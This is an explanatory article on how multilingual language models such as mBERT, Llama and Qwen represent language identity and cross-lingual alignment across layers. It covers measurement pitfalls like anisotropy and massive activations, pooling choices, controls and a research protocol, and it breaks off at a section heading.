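# How Multilingual Language Models Represent Language Identity Across Their Layers

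## What it means for layers to share languages or to keep them apart

A multilingual language model is a neural network that processes text in many languages with one set of learned parameters. Google's mBERT, trained on Wikipedia pages in 104 languages, is an early example, and Meta's Llama models, which generate text, are later ones. The network is a stack of layers, each of which revises the numbers it receives from the layer below. Researchers want to know which layers represent an English sentence and its French translation similarly, and which represent them differently. The answer can help an engineer choose which layers to change to make a model reply in a particular language, or which few to retrain to improve its Hindi.

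Researchers often describe multilingual models as having shared processing in the early and middle layers and language-specific processing in the late ones, based largely on Llama models. Other studies find shared processing only in the middle layers, and some can identify a text's language from every layer. These findings conflict partly because the researchers measured different things, so the definitions come first.

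### From tokens to a prediction

Text enters a model as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Llama-2, a family of models that Meta released in 2023, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. A lookup table supplies a starting vector for each token: a list of 4,096 numbers in the smallest Llama-2 and 8,192 in the largest. The layers (32 in the smallest model, 80 in the largest) then revise that vector in turn, and each does so by addition. Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, write the step in a form that simplifies to

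hₖ = hₖ₋₁ + fₖ(hₖ₋₁ of this token and of all tokens before it)

where hₖ is the vector held for a token after layer k, and fₖ is the computation that layer k performs. The vector keeps its length throughout, so researchers picture it as a stream into which every layer pours something, and call it the residual stream. Its value at a given layer is an activation.

After the last layer, a model like Llama-2 multiplies the vector for the latest token by an output matrix, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary. This gives each token in the vocabulary a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities for the next token. A token scores highly when the final vector points in roughly the direction of that token's row.

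Both ends of the stack are therefore tied to particular words. French *chat* and English *cat* get their starting vectors from different table entries, and each has its own row in the output matrix. Between the two ends, the architecture doesn't determine how similar the two languages' vectors should be. A middle-layer vector can also carry information in directions orthogonal to every row of the output matrix. This information has no direct effect on the output scores, but later layers can still use it.

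"The language" at a given layer can mean either the input language, which is the language of the text the model reads, or the output language, in which it must produce the next token. In ordinary text the two are the same. Wendler and colleagues separated them with a prompt that lists French words, each followed by its Chinese translation, and ends after the French word *fleur* ("flower"). The input language is then French, the output language is Chinese, and the correct next token is 花. Researchers who use only monolingual text cannot tell which of the two a layer represents. With this prompt, English is a third candidate, since Wendler and colleagues divide the path through Llama-2 into three phases and find that English dominates the middle one.

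### Alignment and separability

Cross-lingual alignment measures how much closer a layer's activations are for translations of the same text than for unrelated texts. Language separability measures how accurately a simple classifier can tell languages apart from that layer's activations.

The comparison with unrelated texts is essential to the first definition. *Understanding Cross-Lingual Alignment* (Hämmerl, Libovický and Fraser, 2024), a survey of the field, distinguishes weak from strong alignment. For an English text and its French translation, weak alignment holds if the English text is more similar to its translation than to any other French text. Strong alignment holds if it is also more similar to its translation than to any other English text. A researcher can report the share of translation pairs that pass each test. Neither test requires high absolute similarity, as *How Transliterations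 Improve Crosslingual Alignment* (2024) states explicitly for the weak version. *Why Better Cross-Lingual Alignment Fails for Better Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) uses "weak alignment" differently, to mean that similarity should rise as two texts come closer in meaning, whether or not they are exact translations.

The usual similarity score is the cosine, which is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

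Four words are enough to show how these quantities come apart. Suppose an early layer holds vectors of only three numbers. The first is an offset common to all words, the second carries meaning (1 for cat, −1 for dog), and the third carries language (1 for English, −1 for French):

- English *cat*: (10, 1, 1)
- French *chat*: (10, 1, −1)
- English *dog*: (10, −1, 1)
- French *chien*: (10, −1, −1)

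The cosine of *cat* and *chat* is (100 + 1 − 1) / 102, or 0.98, but even *cat* and *chien*, which share neither meaning nor language, score 98 / 102, or 0.96. Almost all of both figures comes from the offset of 10, so the high cosine of *cat* and *chat* is not evidence that the layer hardly distinguishes English from French. In fact, a classifier that checks the sign of the third number gets the language of all four words right. Hämmerl and colleagues warn that the average cosine between arbitrary activations can also be quite high in real models, and they advise researchers to normalise by it.

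Weak alignment holds in this layer by a small margin (0.98 against 0.96). Strong alignment fails because *cat* and *dog* also score 0.98, so the translation only ties with an unrelated word of the same language.

One form of centring subtracts from each word the mean of its own language, which is (10, 0, 1) for English and (10, 0, −1) for French. *Cat* and *chat* both become (0, 1, 0), so their cosine rises from 0.98 to exactly 1, while *chien* becomes (0, −1, 0), the opposite direction. Subtracting only the overall mean, (10, 0, 0), leaves *cat* at (0, 1, 1) and *chat* at (0, 1, −1), which are at right angles, so their cosine is 0. The measured similarity of two words in the same layer therefore depends heavily on which mean, if any, the researcher subtracts.

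In a late layer, the size of the language value might grow from 1 to 5 while everything else stays the same. *Cat* is then (10, 1, 5) and *chat* is (10, 1, −5). Their cosine falls from 0.98 to 76 / 126, or 0.60, while *cat* and *dog* still score 0.98. A plot of raw cosines would show the languages moving apart, and in one sense they have. But the classifier still scores 100%, and *cat* and *chat* still coincide once the researcher subtracts each language's mean. Their cosine falls because the language signal is stronger, and no shared meaning is lost.

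A layer can be high on both alignment and separability. The best early evidence that this happens in real models comes from *On the Language Neutrality of Pre-trained Multilingual Representations* (Libovický, Rosa and Fraser, 2020). The paper assumes that a sentence's activation is the sum of a language part and a meaning part, as in the four-word example. A linear classifier on mBERT's averaged activations identified a sentence's language, out of 73, with 96.0% accuracy, which was better than dedicated language-identification software. The same model's activations could also be used to match translations. Choosing the sentence with the highest cosine similarity from 3,000 candidates in another language found the right translation 77.6% of the time, averaged over 30 directed language pairs. Subtracting each language's mean from the activations raised this to 83.8%.

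Mean subtraction removes the language signal entirely in the four-word example, but not in mBERT. The classifier still reached 85.3% afterwards, where guessing would give a little over 1%, so the languages must differ in more than their averages. Further training can also weaken translation matching while leaving separability unchanged. Libovický and colleagues tested UDify, a version of mBERT that other researchers had trained further on grammatical analysis. Its language classification was as good as the original's (95.9%), but its translation matching fell from 77.6% to 31.4%.

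Some researchers had judged a model language-neutral if a classifier could not identify the language of a text from the model's activations. In their survey, Hämmerl and colleagues call this an even stricter goal than strong alignment, and object that activations can have both language-neutral and language-specific areas. Chang, Tu and Bergen (2022), in *The Geometry of Multilingual Language Model Representations*, found both in XLM-R, Meta's 100-language model. Some directions in its activations encode things like vocabulary and differ by language, while others, at right angles to them, encode a token's position or part of speech in the same way across languages. After Chang and colleagues adjusted for each language's mean activation, the spaces that 88 languages occupied in the middle and late-middle layers differed on average by less than a five-degree rotation would produce.

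### The order of layers in encoder models

The first detailed work on depth concerned encoders such as mBERT and XLM-R. An encoder processes a whole sentence at once and learns by predicting hidden words. To fine-tune it for a task such as tagging parts of speech, users typically add a small classification layer on top and train the whole model on that task. mBERT drew attention because, after fine-tuning on English alone, it could do the task in other languages.

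Pires, Schlinger and Garrette (2019), in *How multilingual is Multilingual BERT?*, looked for the cause in mBERT's activations. They took 5,000 pairs of translated sentences, averaged each sentence's token activations at every layer, and computed the average difference between the English and German vectors. They added that difference to each English vector and checked whether the nearest German vector was the right translation. In the four-word example the difference would be (0, 0, −2), which moves *cat* onto *chat*. The method found the right translation more than half the time in all but the bottom layers, though it did worse again in the last few. Pires and colleagues suggested that a model trained to fill in missing words may need more language-specific information near the end, because it has to predict a word in a particular language.

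Libovický and colleagues found that the eighth of twelve layers was best for matching translations in both mBERT and XLM-R. Its relative depth, the layer number divided by the number of layers, is 0.67. Relative depth allows comparisons between models of different sizes.

Muller, Elazar and colleagues (2021) ran a more direct test in *First Align, then Predict*. They randomised the parameters of two neighbouring layers of mBERT, fine-tuned the model on one language, and measured the change in accuracy. With layers 1 and 2 randomised and English as the training language, accuracy at parsing sentence structure fell by 0.96 points on English and by an average of 15.77 points on other languages. With layers 11 and 12 randomised, it fell by 0.09 points on English and rose by 1.00 point on other languages. In a related run with the bottom two layers randomised, accuracy fell by 0.91 points on English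 literature and by 5.82 on French, so a change of genre did not have the same effect as a change of language. Muller and colleagues concluded that the lower layers align the languages and the upper layers act as a predictor that is specific to the task but not to any language.

Results like these led to the summary, repeated by Wendler and colleagues, that encoders have language-specific early layers followed by a language-neutral space in later ones, but the detailed findings are more mixed. Muller and colleagues also measured the similarity of Russian and English activations directly, and found that it peaked at about 78% at layer 5 of 12, then declined. Their upper layers are "language-agnostic" in the sense that transfer between languages does not depend on what those layers learned in pretraining, which is compatible with activations that grow less similar. *Emerging Cross-lingual Structure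 in Pretrained Language Models* (2019), which Wendler and colleagues cite in support of the summary, reports that the first few layers are the *most* similar across languages. When the researchers in that study used a learned rotation to link separately trained English and foreign-language models, the best depth depended on the test: higher layers were better for translating words, lower layers for matching sentences, and middle layers for carrying a task from one language to another.

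The same study tested why languages align when a model is trained without translations. Pires and colleagues had suspected that word pieces shared across languages, such as numbers and web addresses, might bring the word pieces around them into a common space. But a model trained without any shared strings scored about one point lower on two of three transfer tasks and one point higher on the third. Sharing parameters mattered far more. Giving each language its own bottom three layers lowered the score on a sentence-inference task by 3.4 points, and giving each its own bottom six lowered it by 22.6.

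Findings about encoders do not apply directly to models like Llama, because the two kinds of model perform different tasks. An encoder fine-tuned to tag nouns and verbs uses the same labels for every language, so its top layers can ignore the language. A decoder-only model predicts the next token from the preceding ones, so its top layers have to produce a word in the right language. Hämmerl and colleagues note that strong alignment can lead generative models to write in the wrong language, and that these models have no obvious point at which alignment should be greatest. The idea that the order of layers results from the training task is still an inference from comparing model families that also differ in size and data. The late drop in mBERT supports it, since mBERT's pretraining also ends in choosing a word.

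### Three accounts of generative models

On one account, generative models share structure across languages in their early layers and become language-specific in later ones. *CLaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for controlling the language in which a model answers, states this most clearly. It examined Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with several tools and concluded that language-specific structure emerges mostly in layers 16 to 32 of the model's 32 layers. *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) similarly finds that the layout of colour words is most alike across languages at the very bottom of the network and diverges with depth. This divergence varies from model to model, and some models keep fairly similar layouts to the end.

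In a rival account, representations are language-specific in the early layers, shared in the middle layers and language-specific again in the final layers. *LinguaMap* (2026) compared activations for exam questions in English and five other languages. Their cosine similarity rose sharply in the early layers, held steady in the middle and declined in the final layers. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) broke activations down into small interpretable components and measured how many languages each one responds to. Components in the early and late layers responded mainly to one language, and those in the middle responded to several. Determiners and prepositions were an exception because their processing was largely language-specific.

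The remaining account holds that a model's input language is recoverable at every layer, alongside shared meaning. *Beto, Bentz, Becas* (2019) reported that all layers of mBERT preserve language-specific information. Martins and Dunn (2026), in *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, tested the idea on Llama 3.2 1B, a small model with 16 layers. They trained a separate classifier for each layer on 5,000 sentences in each of about 200 languages. The score (macro F1, where 1 is perfect) was 0.91 at the first layer and never fell below 0.88. Martins and Dunn do not rule out shared concepts in the middle layers, but they propose describing layers by how strongly they express language identity, not by whether they have it. Their evidence comes from a single model, but it bears on the other accounts, because middle layers that share meaning across languages may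 still contain information about the input language.

These accounts conflict less than they appear to. We can add a middle layer to the four-word example, where the meaning value has grown to 3 and the language value is still 1, so *cat* is (10, 3, 1).

| Layer | Meaning value | Language value | Cosine, *cat* and *chat* | Cosine, *cat* and *chien* | Gap | Language classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
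| Early | 1 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.02 | 100% |
| Middle | 3 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.16 | 100% |
| Late | 1 | 5 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.02 | 100% |

Different measures can give different but correct descriptions of how a model's layers share languages. In one invented model, the raw cosine similarity between translations shows sharing in the early and middle layers and divergence at the end. The gap between that similarity and the similarity of unrelated words shows sharing only in the middle layers, and a classifier can identify the language at every layer.

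The choice of measure cannot explain every disagreement, and the disagreement over the lowest layers is the hardest to explain. Raw cosine similarity starts low and climbs in *LinguaMap*, whereas it is flat over the first two layers in the table. The colour study found its highest similarity, 0.61 to 0.71, before the first layer, but it used a different similarity index and single colour terms rather than whole exam questions.

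## Choosing the texts, the token position and the controls

Before measuring anything, a researcher chooses the kind of text, which tokens' vectors to keep and how to rescale them. Any of these choices can change how the results vary across layers.

### Texts

Parallel corpora, which are collections of sentences with their translations, are the safest material because the content is the same in every language, so topic can't explain a difference between languages. Translators may have carried over phrasing from the original language, though, which would make alignment look a little higher than it is. *Language Surgery in Multilingual Large Language Models* (Lopo, Habibi and colleagues, 2025) lists the sizes of several parallel corpora. FLORES-200 has 2,009 sentences in each of 204 languages, and NTREX-128 has 1,997 in each of 128. Europarl (proceedings of the European Parliament) and transcripts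 of TED talks have many more sentences in fewer languages. The PUD treebanks have only 1,000 sentences per language, but linguists have annotated them all for grammar.

When researchers collect each language's text separately, the samples can differ in topic as well as language. OpenLID, the corpus behind Martins and Dunn's classifier of about 200 languages, comes mostly from news sites, Wikipedia and religious texts. If one language's sample were mostly scripture and another's mostly news, a classifier could score well by recognising scripture. Martins and Dunn ran a test that rules this out for three languages. They took 400,000 Europarl sentences in Spanish, Portuguese and French, computed each language's mean activation, and checked which mean each sentence was closest to. At layers 1, 8 and 16 of Llama 3.2 1B, 98 or 99% of the sentences were closest to their own language's mean. The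 results were similar for TED talks.

Script can make a language very easy to identify. Thai is the only language in OpenLID that uses the Thai script, and the classifier's F1 score for it was 0.99 or 1.00 at every layer. Its F1 score for Hindi was only 0.74 to 0.77, because it confused Hindi with other languages written in Devanagari. The high score for Thai may therefore be due almost entirely to the script.

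Close language pairs make a harder test. Up to 85% of Spanish and Portuguese vocabulary consists of cognates, and some sentences are correct in both languages, such as *Este documento será publicado esta semana* ("This document will be published this week"). Martins and Dunn collected 70 such strings. The tokens are the same in both languages, so any lean towards one language must come from the model. In most layers, the strings' vectors lay between the Spanish and Portuguese means. They began closer to the Portuguese mean and started moving towards the Spanish one at layer 4, but at layer 8 the Portuguese mean was still the closest for 77% of them. Shared vocabulary also affects alignment, because a sentence and its translation that contain the same tokens have similar vectors at layer 0 (the vectors from the lookup table), before any layer has processed them.

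### Which token to read

A sentence of 20 tokens has 20 vectors at each layer, and its translation may have 30. To compare them, researchers usually average the vectors of all the tokens in each sentence into one, which is called mean pooling. *LinguaMap* uses mean pooling because token-by-token comparison is very sensitive to how the tokeniser splits each language, but notes that the average hides differences between individual tokens. Other researchers keep only the vector of the last token, or of one chosen token. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025), a study of how models represent individual words, uses the vector of the last piece of any word that the tokeniser has split.

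In a decoder-only model, only the last token's vector can reflect the whole text. The model also predicts the next token from this vector, so it is the natural choice for studying the output language.

The last token is a riskier choice for studying the input language, because it is often a full stop. At layer 0 a token's vector is just its entry in the lookup table, so English and French full stops have identical vectors and no classifier can tell them apart. In *How Language Directions Align with Token Geometry in Multilingual LLMs*, Kim and Lee (2025) probed the final tokens of sentences in five languages in Llama-3.1-8B. Accuracy rose from 20%, which is chance, at layer 0 to 99.8% at layer 1. Kim and Lee credit the first layer with separating the languages, but shared full stops could also explain the jump. Chinese, which has its own full stop, should then have been an exception. Mean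 pooling avoids the full-stop problem, but at layer 0 it only averages table entries, so a high score there reflects the sentence's vocabulary.

Some evidence comparing the two methods comes from steering, which means adding a vector to a model's activations while it runs. In *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning*, Kirtane and Huang (2026) computed the average difference between English activations and those of another language, and added it to the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as it processed maths problems in that language. Without steering, the model solved 61.0% of the problems, averaged over 12 languages. Vectors from mean pooling raised this to 65.9%, and vectors from the last token lowered it to 59.9%. Kirtane and Huang suspect that the last token reflects its position and punctuation more than its language.

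Lopo and colleagues compared pooling methods for language identification, but only in LaBSE, an encoder trained to give translations similar vectors. A linear probe on its last layer scored an F1 of 71% on FLORES-200 using averaged token vectors, but only 30% using the special token that encoders place at the start of a text as a summary. Probing only the summary token would have suggested that the layer had lost much more of the language signal than it had.

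The gap is smaller or reversed for other properties. *PoolBench* (Agarwal, 2026) compared 19 pooling methods on 17 concepts, such as academic tone and toxicity, in three generative models. The score was the probability that a linear probe ranks a passage with the concept above one without it, so 0.5 is chance. The last token averaged 0.764, and the best method, a more elaborate form of pooling, averaged 0.780. The last token's score also varied more between models than the plain mean's. But *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026) reports that the last token generally did better in the deeper layers of two large models. *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* found that mean and max pooling gave similar results, while the last token could be unstable in generative models. On balance, mean pooling is the better default for the input language,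 but the direct evidence for it comes from an encoder.

### A few very large values

Averaging has its own problem, because a few extreme values can dominate the result. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found that a handful of values inside these models are thousands of times larger than the rest. In the smallest Llama-2, they occur in two of the vector's 4,096 dimensions, at the first token and at the first full stop or newline. The two largest average 2,557 and −1,507, while the median size is 0.2. These values hardly vary with the text, so they contain almost no information about it, but the model needs them. When Sun and colleagues replaced them with their averages, the model's accuracy on a set of standard tasks stayed at 68.9%, but when they set them to zero it fell to 36.8%.

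Suppose both values fall on the first token of a 20-token sentence. Mean pooling divides them by 20, which leaves 128 and −75. If each of the other 4,094 values has magnitude 0.5, the squares of the two large values add to about 22,000 and the squares of the rest to about 1,000. Two unrelated sentences would then have a cosine similarity of 22,000 / 23,000, or 0.96, even if their remaining values were orthogonal. With 100 tokens per sentence, it would be 0.46. Raw similarity therefore depends on the number of tokens, which varies by language because tokenisers split some languages into many more pieces than others.

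In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, Cárdenas Piepereit (2026) found that averaging over all tokens gave a cosine similarity of about 1.000 for almost any pair of words, including random pairs, until he left out the first token.

The effect also changes with depth. In the smallest Llama-2, the massive activations appear at layer 2, stay nearly constant until layer 30 and then shrink, so the raw cosine of any two sentences would tend to be low in the early and late layers and high in the middle. *LinguaMap* found a curve of this shape by averaging over all tokens. So did Lopo and colleagues in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model from Alibaba, where the average cosine between translations was 0.59 at the first layer, 0.92 in the middle and 0.37 at the last. Cárdenas Piepereit saw the first-token problem in the previous version of that model.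 Some of the rise in both studies may therefore be unrelated to shared meaning.

Leaving out the first token removes most of the problem, but not always all of it. *House of Cards* (2024) reports that when a text begins with Llama-2's special start marker, the massive activations occur on the marker instead of the first word, but in the smallest Llama-2 they also remain on the first full stop. Shi, Wang and colleagues studied Qwen3-4B, which has no start marker, in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026). In that model, the first ordinary token acquires the massive activations at layer 7, and from then on its vector is nearly the same for every input.

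Other dimensions are large at most tokens, so leaving out a few tokens doesn't help. Hämmerl, Fastowski and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Anisotropy and Outliers in Multilingual Language Models*, measured the cosine between random pairs of sentences at layer 8 of XLM-R and found an average of 0.92. They then split the cosine of two vectors u and v into one term per dimension:

contribution of dimension i = uᵢvᵢ / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

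One dimension contributed 0.77 of the 0.92. In mBERT, two dimensions contributed 0.55 of the 0.73 average. The large dimensions can differ between languages, although the largest occur in all or most of the languages tested.

*All Bark and No Bite* (2021) finds that one to five dimensions account for most of the variation in similarity scores, and recommends a correction such as standardising before analysing similarity. Standardising replaces each value x with z = (x − μ) / σ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of that dimension over the sample. Centring only subtracts the mean, while dividing by the standard deviation also stops a dimension that varies widely from dominating the result.

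Standardising can also hide a real change between layers. In the late layer of the four-word example, *cat* is (10, 1, 5) and *chat* is (10, 1, −5). Subtracting the overall mean leaves (0, 1, 5) and (0, 1, −5), with a cosine of −0.92. The language value has a standard deviation of 5, so standardising gives (0, 1, 1) and (0, 1, −1), with a cosine of 0. In the early layer, where the language signal is a fifth as strong, the standardised cosine is also 0, so a plot of standardised cosines would show no difference between the two layers. If 90% of the sentences in the sample are English, the overall mean lies close to the English mean, and centring removes far more of the language signal from English sentences than from the others.

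Raw cosines are also hard to compare between models. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) found that the average cosine between different prompts was around 0.2 in a Llama and a Mistral model but around 0.8 in Pythia. A cosine of 0.8 between translations would therefore be high in Llama but about average for different prompts in Pythia.

### Controls

The basic control for alignment is shuffling the translation pairs. *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations* (2026) compared 2,000 pairs of translations with random pairs, matching each Finnish sentence with 50 random English ones and averaging the cosines. Cosine similarity can follow the same curve across layers for random pairs as for translations, so the evidence for alignment is the gap between the two. In *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025),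 that gap was largest in the middle layers.

Hewitt and Liang proposed a control task for probes in 2019. Each distinct word gets a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs, so a probe can beat chance on new text only by memorising words. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task, and *Model Internal Sleuthing* reports it alongside accuracy. Language labels belong to whole sentences, so a simpler control is to shuffle the labels among the training sentences and test on new ones. A score above chance then points to a leak, such as sentences that appear in both the training and test sets.

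Translations can also leak test content into the training set, for instance when it includes the French version of a test sentence. Kirtane and Huang prevented this by putting all versions of an item in the same part of the data. Testing on a different corpus is stricter because it also changes the topics. Lopo and colleagues identified the language of new sentences from their nearest neighbours among 200 FLORES-200 sentences per language. At the first layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B, the F1 score was 84% on other FLORES sentences and 86% on NTREX-128, so the method did not depend on the topics in FLORES. The score fell to 66% on NusaX, a corpus of 12 languages, many of them rare in training data.

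An untrained copy of the model shows how much of a result comes from the architecture alone. Cárdenas Piepereit compared the middle layers of two different models using centred kernel alignment, a widely used similarity index. The index was about 0.01 for the trained models and 0.8 for untrained copies, although the trained models were expected to be more similar. He attributes this to a few dimensions with very large values. A measure based on shared nearest neighbours gave 0.18 to 0.30 for the trained models and 0.05 to 0.06 for the untrained ones.

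Small differences between layers may be noise, which researchers can check by repeating the experiment with several random seeds to vary the sampled sentences and the probe's starting values. Kirtane and Huang used three seeds and found an average gain of 5.29 points from steering, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.04 to 7.77.

### Numbering the layers

A model with L layers produces L + 1 vectors per token, because the lookup table supplies one before the first layer. The colour study numbers these from 0 to L. Other researchers number the first computing layer 0, so their layer 15 is the colour study's layer 16. Software can shift the numbering further by recording the vector that enters a layer instead of the one that leaves it, as Agarwal's supplementary analysis does for Mistral but not for Llama or Gemma. An error of one layer hardly matters in the middle of an 80-layer model, but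 at the bottom it can change the accuracy reported for a layer from chance to near-perfect.

The same layer number can be at different relative depths in different models. Layer 16 is the last layer of Llama 3.2 1B, the midpoint of Llama-3.1-8B and a fifth of the way through the largest Llama-2. But layers at the same relative depth don't necessarily have the same function. Massive activations appear at layer 2 of 32 in the smallest Llama-2 (relative depth 0.06) and layer 9 of 80 in the largest (0.11).

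### A short protocol

1. Choose a parallel corpus such as FLORES-200. Include a close pair of languages, a distant pair, and at least two languages that share a script. Keep a second corpus for testing.
2. Split the data by sentence, with all translations of a sentence in the same part.
3. Save the vector after every layer, with the lookup-table vector as layer 0. Report both layer number and relative depth.
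4. Average over the tokens, leaving out padding and the first token. Look for other tokens with extreme values and leave those out too. Save the last token separately if the output language matters.
5. Compute the mean and standard deviation of each dimension from the training part, with equal numbers of sentences per language. Report raw, centred and standardised results.
6. For alignment, subtract the similarity of random pairs in the same two languages from that of translations.
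7. For separability, train one probe on the true labels and another on shuffled labels, and test both on the second corpus.
8. Repeat everything with several seeds, and once on an untrained copy of the model.

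## Measuring how closely translations match at each layer

Most studies find that the activations for a sentence and its translation are most alike in a model's middle layers. The strength of this evidence depends on the measure. Cosine similarity, the simplest, can produce much the same curve across layers for unrelated sentences, and the measures that avoid this problem each leave out something else.

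### Average cosine similarity

To measure layer l, a researcher takes N pairs of translated sentences, reduces each sentence to one vector, and averages the cosines:

S(l) = (1/N) Σₙ (uₙ · vₙ) / (‖uₙ‖ ‖vₙ‖)

where uₙ and vₙ are the vectors of sentence n and its translation.

*LinguaMap* applies this formula to exam questions in English and in Spanish, French, Japanese, Arabic and Hindi. In Bloom-7.1B, an open model trained on 46 languages, the similarity rose quickly in the early layers and stayed between 0.97 and 0.99 in the middle layers. Between layers 24 and 30 it dropped as low as 0.36 for English and Arabic and 0.42 for English and Hindi. In Qwen-3-32B, a 64-layer model from Alibaba, the similarity from layer 6 to layer 55 was about 0.99 for Spanish and French, 0.95 to 0.97 for Arabic and Japanese, and just under 0.9 for Hindi. It fell only slightly after layer 55.

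*LinguaMap* interprets the early layers as bringing the languages into a shared space, the middle layers as reasoning, and the last layers as determining the language of the answer. If so, retraining only the last layers should stop a model from answering in the wrong language. The researchers retrained only the last layer of Bloom and the last two layers of Qwen, using about 2,000 business exam questions with worked solutions. They then tested Qwen on other exam subjects, with the instructions in English and the question in another language, and used software to identify the language of each answer.

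| Qwen-3-32B layers trained | Answers in the right language | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.4% | 60.5% |
| All | 99.9% | 78.8% |
| Randomly chosen | 98.3% | 1.7% |
| Last two | 99.6% | 74.4% |

*LinguaMap* reports that training 3 to 5% of a model's parameters puts over 98% of answers in the right language. Both figures are slightly too favorable. Qwen reached 97.6% on prompts that included wrong answers in English, where training every layer gave only 76.0%, and the 0.5 billion parameters listed for Bloom are about 7% of its total. Still, the comparison with random layers is good evidence that the last layers are the right ones to retrain.

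It is much weaker evidence that the middle layers share meaning. The researchers also checked the similarity curve after fine-tuning and took its unchanged middle as confirmation. But the middle could not have changed, because frozen layers compute the same vectors for the same prompt, regardless of changes in the layers above them.

*LinguaMap* doesn't report the similarity between unrelated questions, which is a serious gap. Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026) measured the average cosine similarity between random pairs of activations in 21 models in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*. It was 0.95 in Bloom-7.1B and 0.99 in Qwen3-8B, a smaller relative of the Qwen model above. The two papers used different texts, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but unrelated text scored about as high as *LinguaMap*'s translations.

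### Random pairs that follow the same curve

*On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations* shows the problem in a single experiment. The researchers trained four 24-layer models with 1.4 billion parameters each from scratch on English and Finnish. Translated sentence pairs made up 0, 1, 2 or 5% of the training text. In all four models, the average cosine similarity between translations rose steeply between layers 4 and 6, stayed high, and dropped sharply after layer 22. The similarity between random Finnish and English sentences followed the same pattern.

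The climb therefore shows that the model moves all its activations into a narrow region of the space, a property known as anisotropy. It can't be evidence of shared meaning, because random pairs have no meaning in common. A researcher who saw only the curve for translations would have concluded that the model begins to share meaning at layer 4 and stops at layer 22.

One remedy is to rescale the cosine. *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* (2026), which found random-pair cosines above 0.90 in several Qwen models, subtracts the random-pair average μ for the same model and layer and divides by the room that is left:

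corrected similarity = (s − μ) / (1 − μ)

With a baseline of 0.95, cosines of 0.97 and 0.99 become 0.4 and 0.8, so a small difference between raw values near 1 can be a large difference in alignment. With a baseline of 0.2, a cosine of only 0.6 becomes 0.5.

In the Finnish-English study, translations scored well above random pairs, but they also did so in an untrained copy of the model. The researchers suspect that names and other strings that appear in both versions of a sentence cause part of the gap. Subtracting the score for random pairs is therefore necessary but not enough to show learning, because the gap must also exceed the one in the untrained model.

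The missing baseline also affects Lopo and colleagues' comparison of LaBSE with Qwen2.5-0.5B. The models are about the same size, but LaBSE was trained to align translations, while Qwen's alignment is a by-product of ordinary training. LaBSE's average cosine between translations was 0.76 in the middle layer and 0.75 in the last, where its training objective applies. Qwen's was high only in the middle. Qwen's higher peak (0.92) doesn't show that it is better aligned, because unrelated sentences may also score around 0.9 in Qwen and much lower in LaBSE.

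Lopo and colleagues also tested whether skills transfer better between languages with higher similarity, by giving a model examples in one language and testing it in another. The correlation between similarity and accuracy averaged 0.12 for LaBSE and 0.16 for Qwen over four tasks. Qwen's ranged from −0.14 on a commonsense task to 0.53 on recognising paraphrases. They attribute the weak result to the small number of examples, but an uncorrected cosine would be a poor predictor anyway.

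### Translation retrieval

Retrieval replaces the size of the cosine with a ranking: is a sentence closer to its translation than to any other candidate? Kargaran, Modarressi and colleagues (2024), in *MEXA*, give a strict version. Let cᵢⱼ be the cosine between sentence i in some language and sentence j in English, with translations sharing the same number. The score for a layer is

μ(l) = (1/n) Σᵢ 1[cᵢᵢ > cᵢⱼ and cᵢᵢ > cⱼᵢ for every j ≠ i]

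where 1[…] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. This is weak alignment, tested in both directions. Each translation has to beat 2n − 2 rivals, so the chance rate is 1/(2n − 1), or 0.5% for the 100 sentences per language that Kargaran and colleagues used. An offset that raises every cosine by a similar amount hardly changes the ranking.

They compared the retrieval score with raw cosines across 116 languages. In Google's Gemma 1 7B, a language's retrieval score correlated at 0.93 with the model's reading-comprehension accuracy in that language, while the raw cosine of translations correlated at 0.77. In Llama 1 7B, the correlations were 0.84 and 0.65. In both models, the raw cosine of translations also correlated at more than 0.9 with that of non-translations, so languages with high cosines for translations usually had high cosines for non-translations too.

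Kargaran and colleagues plotted retrieval in 20 languages across the 32 layers of Llama 1 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Retrieval was low in the first layers, rose towards the middle, and was much higher for languages with a lot of text on the web. In a two-dimensional map of Llama 3.1's activations, sentences grouped by language at layers 0 and 32. At layer 13 they mixed, except for those in the languages with the least web text. For these languages, the model may have no layer with much shared meaning.

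A retrieval score doesn't measure how much closer a sentence is to its translation than to the other candidates, and it depends on which candidates are included. Finding a translation is harder among 3,000 sentences than among 100, and harder when the sentences share a topic. Retrieval also doesn't compare a sentence with others in its own language, so a layer can get a perfect score even when the languages are far apart.

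Ravisankar, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Can you map it to English?*, show that measured alignment depends heavily on which alternatives a translation is compared with. They took short stories with a right and a wrong ending and checked whether each version was closer to its own translation than to the translation of the other version. At layer 14 of Llama 3.1 8B, 92.9% of Hindi stories passed. When they also required each version to be closer to its translation than to the other version in the same language, only 64.9% passed. Alignment peaked in the middle layers on all their measures. It was usually higher for items the model got right in both languages than for those it got right only in English (30 of 33 comparisons, 8 of them statistically significant).

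### Centred kernel alignment

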